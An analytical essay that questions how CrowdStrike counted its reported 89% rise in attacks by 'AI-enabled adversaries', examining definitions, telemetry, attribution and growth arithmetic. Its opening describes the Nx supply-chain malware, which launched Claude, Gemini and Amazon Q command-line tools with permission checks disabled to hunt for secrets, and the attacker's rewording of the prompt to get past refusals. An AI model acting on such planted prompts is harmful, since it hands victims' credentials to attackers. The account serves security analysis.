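Nx is a tool software developers use to build and test their code. In August 2025, an attacker stole a credential for publishing it and uploaded malicious versions to npm. The malicious code collected passwords and access tokens by itself. It also looked for the command-line AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If the code found one, it started the tool with permission checks turned off and told it to list files that might contain secrets.

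The attacker didn't have to own or pay for any AI, since the victims supplied it. Under the rule of any use, this still counts, because the attacker wrote the prompts and wanted the answers. Whether the AI was important to the attack is doubtful. The cloud-security company Wiz examined data from more than a thousand of the victims. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes what happened at each step:

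- About half of the victims had one of the AI tools installed.
- Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Refusals became more common after the attacker rewrote the prompt to mention "penetration testing", the trade's term for an authorised mock attack.
- Gemini's default settings, which confine it to the folder it is working in, stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
- In many other cases the tools searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

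The conventional part of the malware did most of the damage. The AI got data out in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 files it helped steal contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the first phase of the attack exposed more than 2,000 in all.

These findings matter for one of CrowdStrike's most prominent numbers, which the company describes in three different ways. In the full report, CrowdStrike writes that its teams assisted more than 90 customers that had the malicious code running on their systems. In the press release, it writes that adversaries were "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations". On the report's download page, it goes further still, writing that more than 90 organisations had AI tools "exploited to generate malicious commands and steal sensitive data".

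A computer can run the code without having an AI tool installed, and a tool that receives the prompt can refuse it. If Wiz's rates held for 90 customers, about 45 would have had a tool to attack, and the AI would have stolen something from fewer than 23. The true figures could be higher, because Wiz counted individual users, and one developer with a working tool is enough for an organisation to be affected. CrowdStrike may also have evidence about its customers that it left out, but its report supports only the claim that more than 90 of them ran the code.

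CrowdStrike calls the Nx attacker "unidentified", so it has no named adversary to label "AI-enabled", regardless of how it classifies the AI in the attack.

### Groups at the edge of the label

The same problem affects some of the heaviest AI use in the report. In at least two campaigns against Ukrainian government bodies in late 2025, an attacker with likely ties to Russia used an AI-generated website to deliver malware that AI had written and disguised. CrowdStrike gives the attacker no name, so the 89% excludes these campaigns on a strict reading of "adversary". RENAISSANCE SPIDER used far less AI, for a translation, but its attacks may be counted. The strict reading also excludes more than 150 unnamed clusters of activity. CrowdStrike says these have not yet met its standards for a name, but they may still use AI.

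Malware that merely poses as an AI product should not count, but COOKIE SPIDER's SHAMOS malware is a less clear case. Criminals spread it through advertisements that led to shared ChatGPT conversations, where people looking for help with their Macs found instructions and ran the malicious commands. CrowdStrike treats this as exploiting trust in AI. But somebody presumably had to get ChatGPT to produce the instructions, and that would be enough if any use of AI counts.

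The rules also need to specify how long the label lasts. CrowdStrike reported that NITRO SPIDER used AI-generated decoys in 2024 and that SCATTERED SPIDER likely got a script from a language model in 2023. Its 2026 chapter on AI mentions neither group. If one use makes a group AI-enabled permanently, both counted in 2025. If analysts need new evidence every year, both may have dropped out of the count, even if they had only become better at hiding their use of AI. The choice affects the growth rate as well as the list of groups.

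CrowdStrike's summary of its 2025 hunting report named two more groups, EMBER BEAR and CHARMING KITTEN, as users of generative AI, but the 2026 chapter did not. Including these and the seven, CrowdStrike has publicly connected at least 11 groups with AI use since 2023. The list behind the 89% is probably longer than the seven.

### When most groups use AI

A loose definition of "AI-enabled" is most useful while few groups meet it. By August 2026, CrowdStrike was writing that both criminal and state groups "routinely use generative AI", especially for simple commands after a break-in. Adam Meyers told reporters that AI was "being used everywhere", according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, but he was talking about signals that CrowdStrike checks for possible attacks, which can include harmless activity by customers' own AI agents. That caveat doesn't apply to CrowdStrike's statement about groups'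 routine use.

If every group CrowdStrike tracks has used AI at least once, "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" means attacks by all tracked adversaries, and the growth rate is the same for both. The label would still be accurate, but it would not distinguish a group that once used AI to translate a web page from one that relies on AI every day.

The stricter rules would stay useful for longer because analysts could still separate groups that depend on AI from groups that have tried it, though they would need to know much more about each one. CrowdStrike already seems to be moving towards a narrower category. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), Meyers mentions about 26 "agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. His examples are groups that ran an AI agent during the break-in, such as VAULT PANDA,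 whose agent issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. If all 26 are named adversaries, they make up about 9% of the more than 290 that CrowdStrike was tracking by then.

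## The data CrowdStrike draws on

To count attacks by AI-enabled groups, CrowdStrike needs records of attacks, the name of the group behind each one, and evidence that the group uses AI. These can come from different places. A sensor might record PUNK SPIDER breaking into one company, while the evidence that the group uses AI comes from a script found at another. CrowdStrike doesn't state which sources it used for the 89% figure, but its reports describe most of its sources.

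Within Counter Adversary Operations, the OverWatch team of threat hunters searches customers' telemetry for intruders, and the Intelligence team studies adversary groups and identifies new ones. CrowdStrike describes the 2026 report as a summary of the Intelligence team's analysis, though several of its cases come from OverWatch or from the consultants who investigate breaches.

The last column of the table is a judgement about what each source could contribute, since CrowdStrike doesn't explain this.

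| Source | What it can reveal | Possible use for the 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Customer telemetry, searched by OverWatch | Intruders' actions on monitored computers, accounts and cloud systems | A yearly count of attacks |
| Incident response | How an intruder got in and what they did before anyone noticed | A yearly count, without the cases already in telemetry |
| Research on malware and servers | Groups' tools, habits and preparations | Attribution and the AI label |
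| Ransomware leak sites | Victims that groups name publicly to make them pay | A count of ransomware victims only |
| Online forums | What users say about AI models | At most, the AI label |
| Honeypots (decoy systems) | How attackers treat a target that CrowdStrike controls | Mainly the AI label |
| Outside reports | Cases that other companies handled | Mainly the AI label |

### Telemetry and its blind spots

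Telemetry is the most likely basis for the count. CrowdStrike writes that it observed PUNK SPIDER's 198 intrusions "across CrowdStrike telemetry", so it can use telemetry to count a group's intrusions in a year.

CrowdStrike records 7 trillion events a day, according to its 2026 hunting report, which is far too many to count each one as an attack. An event is a single recorded action, such as a program starting or a user logging in. Automated systems reduce these to about 14 million leads a day, or one for every 500,000 events. OverWatch sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

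Many suspicious events are harmless. In April 2026, a researcher published code for exploiting CopyFail, a flaw in the Linux operating system. CrowdStrike found that about 94% of the related events in the first 24 hours came from people testing the public code. Hunters had to pick out the real attacks, including one by the Belarusian group UMBRAL BISON on a Ukrainian government body.

Telemetry also has gaps, because many devices don't run a sensor. In one attack in mid-2025, SCATTERED SPIDER copied a company's database of user accounts within three hours and touched only one computer that had security software. CrowdStrike knows from another company's report that PUNK SPIDER once ran its ransomware from an unpatched webcam. CrowdStrike also cited "limited visibility" as the reason it couldn't determine how the Chinese group HOLLOW PANDA had broken into a series of VPN devices, which give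 staff remote access to a network.

Information operations may leave no trace in telemetry. CrowdStrike would have to find these campaigns through public material or other researchers' work, and it would need a rule for counting the "attacks" in each one.

### Investigations, research and decoys

Incident responders can examine a breach in more depth than a hunter watching it live, and can trace it back to before the customer noticed it. But organisations usually call them after something has gone wrong, so their cases probably overrepresent serious attacks. Their cases can also overlap with those seen in telemetry. CrowdStrike's consultants and OverWatch both worked on the malicious Nx packages, for example, so adding the two teams' cases together could count some victims twice.

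CrowdStrike rarely identifies the source of a particular statistic. In its 2026 report, it writes that attackers used valid accounts in 35% of "cloud incidents". CyberScoop describes the same figure as a share of incident-response cases, which would limit it to breaches serious enough to need investigators, but readers couldn't know this from the report alone.

The Intelligence team's research can reveal an operation before it has a victim. CrowdStrike examined internet infrastructure and found additional attackers likely setting up servers for a phishing technique that COZY BEAR, a Russian group, had used earlier. Such research helps analysts connect attacks to groups. Analysts can also find AI use by taking malware apart, as with LAMEHUG, which has built-in requests to a model. This research is a poor basis for counting attacks because a phishing server could have no victims or hundreds.

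Honeypots have a similar limitation, because the number of attacks on them depends partly on how many CrowdStrike sets up and how tempting they are. They include the login details CrowdStrike left in a public code repository and, in 2026, decoys that attackers tried to break into through flaws in AI-related server software.

### The forum chart

CrowdStrike's chart of forum discussions shows mentions of ten AI models during 2025. Users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model, or 6.5 times as often as the next most mentioned. CrowdStrike's download page calls the sites "criminal forums", although law-abiding people used them too.

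The chart measures how often people mention language models. CrowdStrike says mentions rose mainly when a company released a new version, when users commented on a model's performance, or when a service went down. The labelled peaks include two ChatGPT outages and complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Mentions of Grok rose most after it produced racist, antisemitic and explicit content. Some users also say "ChatGPT" when they mean any language model.

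The total counts mentions, so a criminal's complaint about an outage raises it, but daily use of DeepSeek doesn't unless the criminal posts about it. A post could help analysts label a group AI-enabled if they knew who wrote it and it described that person using AI in an attack. A chart of total mentions can't help them do this because it shows neither detail.

### From a sensor record to a named group

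CrowdStrike published an unusually detailed timeline of a February 2026 attack by CORDIAL SPIDER, a criminal group. The attack is too recent to be part of the 89%, but the timeline shows how a record becomes an attributed incident. The table adds the judgements people had to make, as far as they can be inferred from CrowdStrike's account.

| Minute | What happened | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
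| 0 | A caller led an employee to a fake login page, which captured the employee's details | None yet, because security teams can't detect such a call by itself |
| 1 | The attacker logged in through a connection that appeared to be near the employee | None yet |
| 4 | The attacker registered a device for the account's extra security check, which alerted OverWatch | Is this worth investigating? |
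| 4–10 | Hunters examined the fake page's address, the new logins and the device registration | Is this an attack, and which group is behind it? |
| 10 | OverWatch notified the customer | Is the evidence strong enough to act on? |
| 16–19 | The customer removed the device and ended the attacker's sessions | Has the attacker lost all access? |
| 20 onward | The attacker kept trying to get back in and failed | Are these attempts part of the same attack? |

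Identifying the group was probably the hardest step. Another criminal group, SNARKY SPIDER, also phones employees, sends them to fake login pages and steals files from online business applications. CrowdStrike tells the two apart by their habits. CORDIAL SPIDER typically registers ordinary phones and downloads files with a program it likely wrote itself, while SNARKY SPIDER uses software that imitates an Android phone and downloads files by hand. In the February case, the customer stopped the attack before any files were taken, so hunters could not use the download method to identify the group. CrowdStrike does not say how confident it is in the attribution or mention a later review.

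To include the case in a yearly total, analysts would also have to decide whether to count attacks in which nothing is stolen. Long intrusions can be hard to assign to a single year. The Chinese group WARP PANDA kept access to one victim from October 2023 to mid-2025, and analysts could count that intrusion in the year it began, the year it was discovered or all three years. Deciding whether an attack belongs in an AI count is a separate judgement. The published account of the CORDIAL SPIDER attack describes no use of AI, so the case could enter a count like the 89% only if analysts had found the group using AI elsewhere and counted all its attacks.

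CrowdStrike does not attribute many attacks to a named adversary, so a count limited to named adversaries would exclude them. In December 2025, attackers rushed to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and OverWatch handled more than 800 leads at more than 80 victims in four days. CrowdStrike attributed some of the activity to VAULT PANDA and GENESIS PANDA, but left much of it unattributed, including cryptocurrency miners and ransomware.

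### How the count can rise without more attacks

CrowdStrike's attack count can rise simply because it gains customers. If it monitors 20% more organisations and the average number of attacks on each stays the same, it will record about 20% more attacks. Dividing attacks by the number of customers would correct for this, but CrowdStrike doesn't state whether it did so.

CrowdStrike can also monitor more of each customer's systems because, during 2025, it extended OverWatch's hunting to data that customers collect from other companies' products. According to its product descriptions, this lets hunters search records from network edge devices, email security and online applications. CrowdStrike might therefore have counted a firewall attack in 2025 that it would have missed in 2024.

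CrowdStrike acknowledges this kind of effect for attacks on cloud systems. It attributes the increase in the activity it identified to attackers' efforts "alongside CrowdStrike OverWatch's cloud hunting efforts". In the baseline year, CrowdStrike's *2024 Threat Hunting Report* described OverWatch as developing new techniques for hunting in cloud services. Some of the 37% rise in cloud intrusions in 2025 may therefore come from better searching, but CrowdStrike does not estimate how much.

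The cloud figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. In August 2025, CrowdStrike reported 136% more cloud intrusions in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024, but its 2026 report gives a rise of only 37% for the full year. If there were 100 intrusions in 2024, the first figure implies 236 by June 2025, while the second implies only 137 by December. The first figure may have compared monthly rates, but that would mean 118 intrusions by June and just 19 in the rest of the year. More plausibly, CrowdStrike changed what it counted or later found more cases from 2024. The 2026 figure covers "cloud-conscious" intrusions, which may be a narrower category, but the report doesn't explain the term or the difference between the two figures.

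Better attribution can raise a count too. CrowdStrike's 266% increase in cloud intrusions by state groups covers only groups it has "named". If analysts connect an old cluster of activity to a named group, that group's total rises even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it also assigned 2024 attacks to the 24 adversaries it named in 2025, and their effect on growth depends on that.

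Finally, analysts can search harder for one group. OverWatch has noticed intruders installing a login-security app on virtual machines (simulated computers), which ordinary users seldom do. Once hunters know about a habit like this, they can look for it across all their customers. This can change a total considerably if the group is busy. CrowdStrike says FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, for example, accounted for 44% of all intrusions at technology companies in the year to June 2026. It also reports that the group's activity doubled in 2025, but doesn't say whether it searched for the group in the same way in both years.

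These effects multiply. Suppose CrowdStrike gained 20% more customers and also became 20% better at finding and attributing attacks on each one. Its count would rise by 44% with no change in attackers, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A reported increase of 89% would then reflect a real increase of about 31%, since 1.89 ÷ 1.44 is about 1.31. The report doesn't include the data needed to replace these hypothetical 20% figures with real ones.

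The 89% figure could be too low as well as too high, because changes in the data can also hide an increase. If attackers move to devices without sensors, CrowdStrike will record fewer attacks. Missing data may have had a similar effect on its ransom figures. The average recorded demand fell by 80.6% in 2025, and CrowdStrike thinks this was partly because fewer groups disclosed their demands early in the year.

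SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike's earlier hunting reports counted only intrusions in which a person was actively controlling the attack. The 2026 edition also includes automated attacks, and CrowdStrike announced this change next to its figure for overall growth, which was about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) concludes that a simple chart of growth over several years would be inappropriate because of the new method. CrowdStrike published the 89% figure before this change, without a comparable note.

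### Research on what security companies miss

Outside researchers can rarely test a security company's coverage, because the data is expensive and the licences are strict. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues got access to such data for *A different cup of TI?* (2020) when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading providers. The agreement didn't allow them to name the providers.

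They compared the indicators that the two had published from 2013 to 2018 about 22 groups both claimed to track. Indicators are technical traces, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. On average, only 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file fingerprints appeared in both providers' data. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for internet addresses. When both providers published the same indicator, one was more than a month behind the other on average, though this result comes from only a few dozen cases.

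The low overlap suggests that each provider saw only part of what these groups did. It doesn't show that they missed 96% of attacks, because a group can use a different server or a slightly altered file for each victim. Two companies could therefore both know about a campaign without having any indicators in common. But if they were watching different victims, their counts of a group's attacks could differ widely, and so could the growth rates based on those counts.

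Combining more sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer network with more than 4,000 members who shared information about attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that the network mostly collected what industry sources already had.

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined 629 public reports by security companies from 2009 to 2018 to see which attacks the companies choose to write about. Only 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and non-profits, and 22 made these attacks their main subject. The researchers argue that companies prefer cases with prominent victims, notorious attackers or unusual methods because public reports also serve as advertising.

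FANCY BEAR was one of their test cases. Of 57 company reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society, although one company's investigation of a phishing campaign had found that 36% of the targets were in civil society. Reports that customers pay for may neglect it less. In the paid material that Bouwman and colleagues studied, civil society was the third most common subject, after government and finance.

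The same preferences could affect which cases of AI use become well known. LAMEHUG had a notorious attacker, government victims and a new method, and CrowdStrike gave it a full page despite judging it no more effective than ordinary malware. A well-written phishing email to a small charity would be a much less attractive subject, and it wouldn't appear in CrowdStrike's telemetry either if the charity had no CrowdStrike sensor.

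Even if CrowdStrike misses half of all attacks, its percentage increase will be right as long as the attacks it misses grow as fast as the ones it finds. That may not be true of attacks that use AI. If AI made it cheaper to attack small organisations that don't buy CrowdStrike's products, those attacks could have grown by much more than 89% without affecting the figure.

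## What the 89% counts

The phrase "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" can mean two things. An actor-level count includes every attack by a group known to use AI, even if the attack didn't involve AI. An attack-level count includes only the attacks in which analysts found AI use. CrowdStrike doesn't say which it used. The evidence favours an actor-level count, mainly because a chart labelled as showing AI threats appears to show the growth in all of the groups' activity.

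The two counts can give very different results. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and uses AI in five of them each year:

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the group's attacks (actor-level) | 100 | 189 | +89% |
| Attacks in which it used AI (attack-level) | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The group used AI in the same number of attacks as before, but the share of its attacks that involved AI fell from 5% to 2.6%. The actor-level count can also miss a real change. If the group had carried out 100 attacks each year and used AI in five of them in 2024 and 50 in 2025, the actor-level count would not change, while the attack-level count would rise by 900%.

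The share of attacks that involve AI connects the two rates:

attack-level growth = (1 + actor-level growth) × (AI share in 2025 ÷ AI share in 2024) − 1

The rates are equal only if that share stays the same. With actor-level growth of 89%, attacks using AI would have risen 278% if the share had doubled and fallen 5.5% if it had halved.

### From AI-enabled groups to AI-enabled attacks

CrowdStrike applies "AI-enabled" to the groups wherever it gives the figure in the full report. It does the same in its blog post of 24 February 2026 and in that day's podcast episode, *Speed, Stealth, and AI* (2026). But the subheading of its press release from the same day applies the term to the attacks. Later coverage varies, as the table shows. This coverage includes IT Brew's *AI attack surface increasing so is defense* (2026), from March, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), about the hunting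 report CrowdStrike published in August.

| Source | Wording for the 89% | What is "AI-enabled" |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, full report | "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" | The groups |
| CrowdStrike, press release subheading | "AI-enabled attacks" | The attacks |
| Infosecurity Magazine, opening sentence | "AI-enabled cyber-attacks" | The attacks |
| IT Brew | "AI-enabled adversary attacks" | Probably the groups |
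| CrowdStrike, August hunting report | "AI-enabled adversary activity" | The groups |
| CyberScoop, on the hunting report | "AI-enabled malicious activity" | The activity |
| eSecurity Planet, summary | "AI-enabled cyber threats" | The threats |

Readers of the subheading will reasonably conclude that attacks using AI nearly doubled, but CrowdStrike's report doesn't count such attacks. CrowdStrike may have changed the original phrase only to shorten it, and the body of the press release returns to "AI-enabled adversaries". Infosecurity Magazine and eSecurity Planet also give a version closer to the original further down in their articles, so their readers get both meanings.

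The period changed too. The 89% compares the calendar years 2024 and 2025, and CrowdStrike repeats in its hunting report that the increase happened in 2025. CyberScoop, writing about that report in August 2026, places the increase "during the past year". This is still the February figure, but a reader could easily take it for a new measurement covering the hunting report's own period, July 2025 to June 2026, which excludes the first half of 2025.

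The original wording suggests an actor-level count. In the sentence before the figure, CrowdStrike writes that most threat actors with AI in their operations have increased "their attack volume", which would normally mean all their attacks. The executive summary joins the two statements with a colon, as though the 89% measured that same volume. But the wording is weak evidence, because CrowdStrike published the conflicting subheading on the same day.

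### The growth rates in CrowdStrike's chart

CrowdStrike's main chart on AI provides the stronger evidence. Under the heading "Threats from AI", it compares the "number of incidents" in 2024 and 2025. It gives four percentages, which presumably belong to its four example groups. The table pairs groups and percentages in the order they appear in the chart's text.

| Group | Apparent increase in the chart | What CrowdStrike reports elsewhere about all the group's activity |
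|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | 109% | It "more than doubled" |
| PUNK SPIDER | 134% | Intrusions rose 134%, to 198 |
| FANCY BEAR | 16% | No overall rate |
| RENAISSANCE SPIDER | 88% | No overall rate |

Evidence besides the order supports the first two pairings. PUNK SPIDER's overall growth rate is one of the four percentages, and of the other three, only 109% could describe activity that more than doubled. Only the order supports matching 16% to FANCY BEAR and 88% to RENAISSANCE SPIDER, so those two pairings are less certain.

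#### PUNK SPIDER and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA

PUNK SPIDER provides the best evidence. CrowdStrike's ransomware chapter reports the group's 198 intrusions and their growth rate in a passage that doesn't mention AI. The same growth rate then appears in a chart of threats from AI. A chart limited to intrusions in which PUNK SPIDER ran AI-generated scripts would show that rate only if the group had used such scripts in the same share of its intrusions each year.

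That seems unlikely, because CrowdStrike writes that PUNK SPIDER and others "increasingly" used AI-generated scripts, continuing a trend from 2024. If the share had doubled, for example, PUNK SPIDER's intrusions using AI would have risen by 368%. "Increasingly" might only mean that such intrusions became more numerous along with all the others, but an exact match would still take some luck.

The 134% increase also doesn't match any whole number of intrusions in 2024, given the 2025 total of 198. A 2024 count of 85 gives 133%, and 84 gives 136%. CrowdStrike may have calculated the percentage before making a small correction to the total. The same odd figure appears in both places, which suggests that both came from one calculation.

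FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's apparent 109% fits less exactly. In the full report, CrowdStrike says only that the group's activity "doubled", and in the press release that it "more than doubled". CrowdStrike describes the group using AI in its fake-employee operation, but the group also runs other operations. CrowdStrike (2025) reported responding to 304 FAMOUS CHOLLIMA incidents in 2024, of which nearly 40% involved insider activity. A count of attacks limited to the insider cases would have started from about 120 incidents and could have grown much faster or slower than the group's activity as a whole.

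#### FANCY BEAR and RENAISSANCE SPIDER

Counting attacks raises a different problem for the other two groups. FANCY BEAR deployed its LAMEHUG malware in mid-2025, and CrowdStrike calls this the first time it had observed the group building requests to a language model into malware. A count of such attacks would start from zero in 2024, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The same applies to RENAISSANCE SPIDER, whose AI-translated lure dates from March 2025. Both groups may have used AI in 2024 in ways that CrowdStrike left out of the report, which would give a count of AI-enabled attacks a 2024 baseline. If the chart instead shows all their incidents, the percentages can be explained without any unreported AI use.

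The chart's heading, "Threats from AI", would then be misleading, because it would cover all 198 of PUNK SPIDER's intrusions when perhaps only a few involved AI.

### Other explanations

The chart and the 89% may come from separate calculations. CrowdStrike places them on neighbouring pages but doesn't say that they share a method. The report doesn't rule out that CrowdStrike's analysts used the groups' ordinary totals to illustrate the chapter and calculated the 89% from a separate set of attacks in which they had found AI.

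An attack-level count would have been difficult, however, because analysts would have had to look for AI use in every attack in both years. For an actor-level count, they only have to decide once per group whether it uses AI, and then they can use totals the company already keeps. There would also be no obvious reason to leave unnamed attackers, such as the one behind the malicious Nx packages, out of an attack-level count, yet CrowdStrike describes the figure as covering "adversaries".

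The two methods would also give the same result if the groups had used AI in every attack. This is conceivable for a group that relies on AI for its false identities, but hardly for PUNK SPIDER, which has ordinary tools for most of what it does. CrowdStrike could also have combined the methods by counting all attacks by named AI users and adding AI-assisted attacks by unidentified attackers. If the named groups were much busier than the unidentified attackers, the result would still behave mostly like an actor-level count.

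A count of actors is therefore the most likely basis for the 89%, but this is an inference from one exact match, one approximate match and the wording.

### The same groups or a new list each year

An actor-level count also needs a list of groups, and the analysts have to decide whether to use the same list for both years. Suppose group A carries out 100 attacks each year and group B carries out 89. CrowdStrike knows in both years that A uses AI, but doesn't learn that B does until year two. The count rises 89%, from 100 to 189, if each year has its own list, and doesn't change if both years use the same one.

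| Method | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing list: groups with the label in each year | 100 (A) | 189 (A and B) | +89% |
| Fixed list: the same groups in both years | 189 (A and B) | 189 (A and B) | 0% |

Neither group attacked more often. The whole 89% increase comes from the change in the list, which added B's existing attacks to the second total. B may not have changed its methods either, since analysts could have discovered in year two that it had been using AI all along.

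CrowdStrike's wording suggests that the 89% figure covers the same list of groups in both years. To say that most groups using AI "increased their attack volume compared to 2024", the analysts needed each group's total for both years, including groups not yet labeled AI-enabled in 2024. It would then have been natural to add up each year's totals for those same groups.

The chart also suggests that CrowdStrike used the same list of adversaries for both years. It compares both years for FANCY BEAR and RENAISSANCE SPIDER, although the only AI use the report describes for either group is from 2025. If CrowdStrike had made a separate list for each year based on those cases, neither group would have had a 2024 total to compare.

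The phrase "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" could also imply a changing list. Read literally, in 2024 it means attacks by groups that were using AI that year, so counting them would require a separate list for 2024. CrowdStrike could even have counted a group's attacks only from the date of its first known AI use, which might have excluded all of RENAISSANCE SPIDER's attacks before March 2025.

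The choice probably matters less for the busiest groups. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* for the previous year described FAMOUS CHOLLIMA using generative AI to create fake job candidates in 2024, so the group could be on both years' lists. PUNK SPIDER may be on both too, if it was part of the 2024 trend in AI-generated scripts. In that case, a change in the list would mainly affect groups whose AI use CrowdStrike discovered in 2025.

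A fixed list can still distort the result, depending on when the analysts draw it up. Suppose a third group, C, used AI in year one, carried out 50 attacks and then disbanded. If the analysts choose their groups at the end of year two, they may leave C out and report no change. With C included, the total falls from 239 to 189, a drop of 21%. To avoid this distortion, an analyst looking back from the end of 2025 would have had to deliberately include groups that had since become inactive.

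### A worked example with two known groups

CrowdStrike has published enough numbers to estimate the 2024 and 2025 totals for two of the groups. PUNK SPIDER's totals are about 85 and 198. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA had 304 incidents in 2024, and growth of 109% would bring that to about 635 in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | 304 | 635 | +109% |
| PUNK SPIDER | 85 | 198 | +133% |
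| Both | 389 | 833 | +114% |

(PUNK SPIDER's rate differs from the published 134% because of the rounded starting count.)

If both groups are in the count with roughly these numbers, all the other groups together must have grown by less than 89%. Otherwise they could not have brought the total down from 114%. How many attacks the others carried out depends on how fast they grew:

| Assumed growth of all other groups | Their attacks, 2024 to 2025 | Total, 2024 to 2025 | Share of the 2025 total from the two known groups |
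|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 111 to 111 | 500 to 944 | 88% |
| 50% | 251 to 377 | 640 to 1,210 | 69% |
| 80% | 1,098 to 1,976 | 1,487 to 2,809 | 30% |

All three totals rise by 89%. The growth rates for the other groups are invented, so none of the rows is an estimate of CrowdStrike's real total. The 50% rate is at least plausible, since CrowdStrike reports that activity rose by 38% for Chinese groups and by 130% for North Korean groups.

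The count might cover only the four groups in the chart. If FANCY BEAR went from about 135 incidents to 157, an increase of 16%, then FANCY BEAR and the two known groups would together have grown by 89%. Adding RENAISSANCE SPIDER's incidents would barely change that result, since its own increase appears to be 88%. A longer list is more likely, though, because CrowdStrike has publicly connected more than four groups with AI.

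#### Doubts about FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's total

The estimate of 635 is the weakest number in the example. It assumes that the 304 incidents and the chart's 109% are based on the same definition of an incident. CrowdStrike describes the 304 as incidents it "responded to" on its page about the 2025 report, but as incidents "uncovered" in its announcement (CrowdStrike, 2025), which could include cases that the company found but did not handle. PUNK SPIDER's total counts intrusions seen in telemetry, so adding the two groups together may also mix different units.

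CrowdStrike also counted more than 320 fake-employee cases involving FAMOUS CHOLLIMA in the year to June 2025. According to CyberScoop, Adam Meyers said the group's activity had risen by 220% in those 12 months, about twice the growth rate in the chart.

These numbers can be consistent. About 120 of the 304 incidents in 2024 involved insiders. Even if all of those occurred in the second half of the year, at least 200 of the later cases must have occurred in the first half of 2025, which is possible if the group's total for 2025 was 635. The growth rates could differ because they cover different 12-month periods. But CrowdStrike may also have changed what it counted, in which case the 635 could be far from the actual total.

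CrowdStrike's reported 130% growth in incidents linked to North Korea provides a rough check. If incidents linked to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA grew by 109%, those linked to the country's other groups must together have grown by more than 130%. This is consistent with CrowdStrike's statement that STARDUST CHOLLIMA, another North Korean group, became much more active. CrowdStrike's chapter on AI doesn't mention STARDUST CHOLLIMA, but if the 89% figure includes it, incidents linked to the remaining groups in the count must have grown even more slowly to keep the total at 89%.

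### How a few busy groups can dominate

In the middle row of the example, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounts for more than half of all attacks in 2025. Growth falls from 89% to 71% without it, and to 50% without PUNK SPIDER as well. A decision about one group, such as whether a fake employee counts as an "attack", could therefore change the result more than decisions about a dozen groups with few attacks.

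This happens because the example uses a pooled growth rate, calculated by adding up all the groups' attacks before comparing the years. Each group affects the pooled rate in proportion to its first-year attacks. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounts for 78% of the two known groups' first-year attacks, so their pooled growth of 114% is closer to its 109% than to PUNK SPIDER's 134%.

Averaging the groups' growth rates gives each group equal weight, however many attacks it carries out. If one group goes from two attacks to ten and another stays at 400, their growth rates are 400% and 0%. The average is 200%, but their combined total rises only about 2%, from 402 to 410.

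CrowdStrike's phrase "increase in the number of attacks" implies a pooled rate. The chart weakly supports this, because the simple average of its four percentages is about 87%, and rounding can't explain the difference from 89%. CrowdStrike could still have averaged the rates of a longer list of groups, but then it would have been wrong to call the result an increase in the number of attacks.

A pooled rate doesn't show what happened to a typical group, and neither does CrowdStrike's statement that "most" groups increased their attacks. Suppose nine groups each go from 10 attacks to 11, while a tenth goes from 100 to 260. The total rises by 89%, from 190 to 359, and every group has increased its attacks, but nine of the ten have done so by only 10%.

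## Whether the increase shows an effect of AI

Readers can easily take the 89% as a measure of what AI did for attackers, even though it probably covers all attacks by groups known to use AI. The headline of TechIntelPro's *CrowdStrike 2026 Report* (2026) continues "AI Fuels 89% Adversary Surge". The reasoning behind such a headline has four steps:

1. These groups use AI.
2. Their attacks rose by 89%.
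3. AI lets attackers do more.
4. So AI drove the rise.

The first three statements could all be true and the conclusion still false, because a group that uses AI can increase its attacks for other reasons. The conclusion also requires that these groups' attacks would have risen much less without AI, and CrowdStrike does not estimate how much they would have risen.

CrowdStrike doesn't say in its February report that AI caused the increase, but it encourages the idea. On the report's download page, CrowdStrike (2026) shows the figure directly above a description of AI as a "force multiplier for cyberattacks". In the press release, Adam Meyers calls the situation "an AI arms race". By August, the company was attributing the 89% increase partly to attackers' use of AI to scale their operations.

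### The case for an effect

CrowdStrike has good reasons to count by group. AI often leaves no trace in a single attack, since a well-translated lure looks like one written by a fluent speaker. A count of proven AI use would miss many of these cases. Defenders also plan against groups. A manufacturer preparing for PUNK SPIDER needs to know how often the group attacks and how it gets in, and gains little from knowing which intrusions used a script from Gemini.

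AI also plausibly raises attackers' output. CSIS argues that AI reduces the time people need to run familiar attacks at scale. It cites the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one capable attacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits faster and automate reconnaissance across hundreds of servers. The attacker still directed every stage, but achieved far more than they could have without AI.

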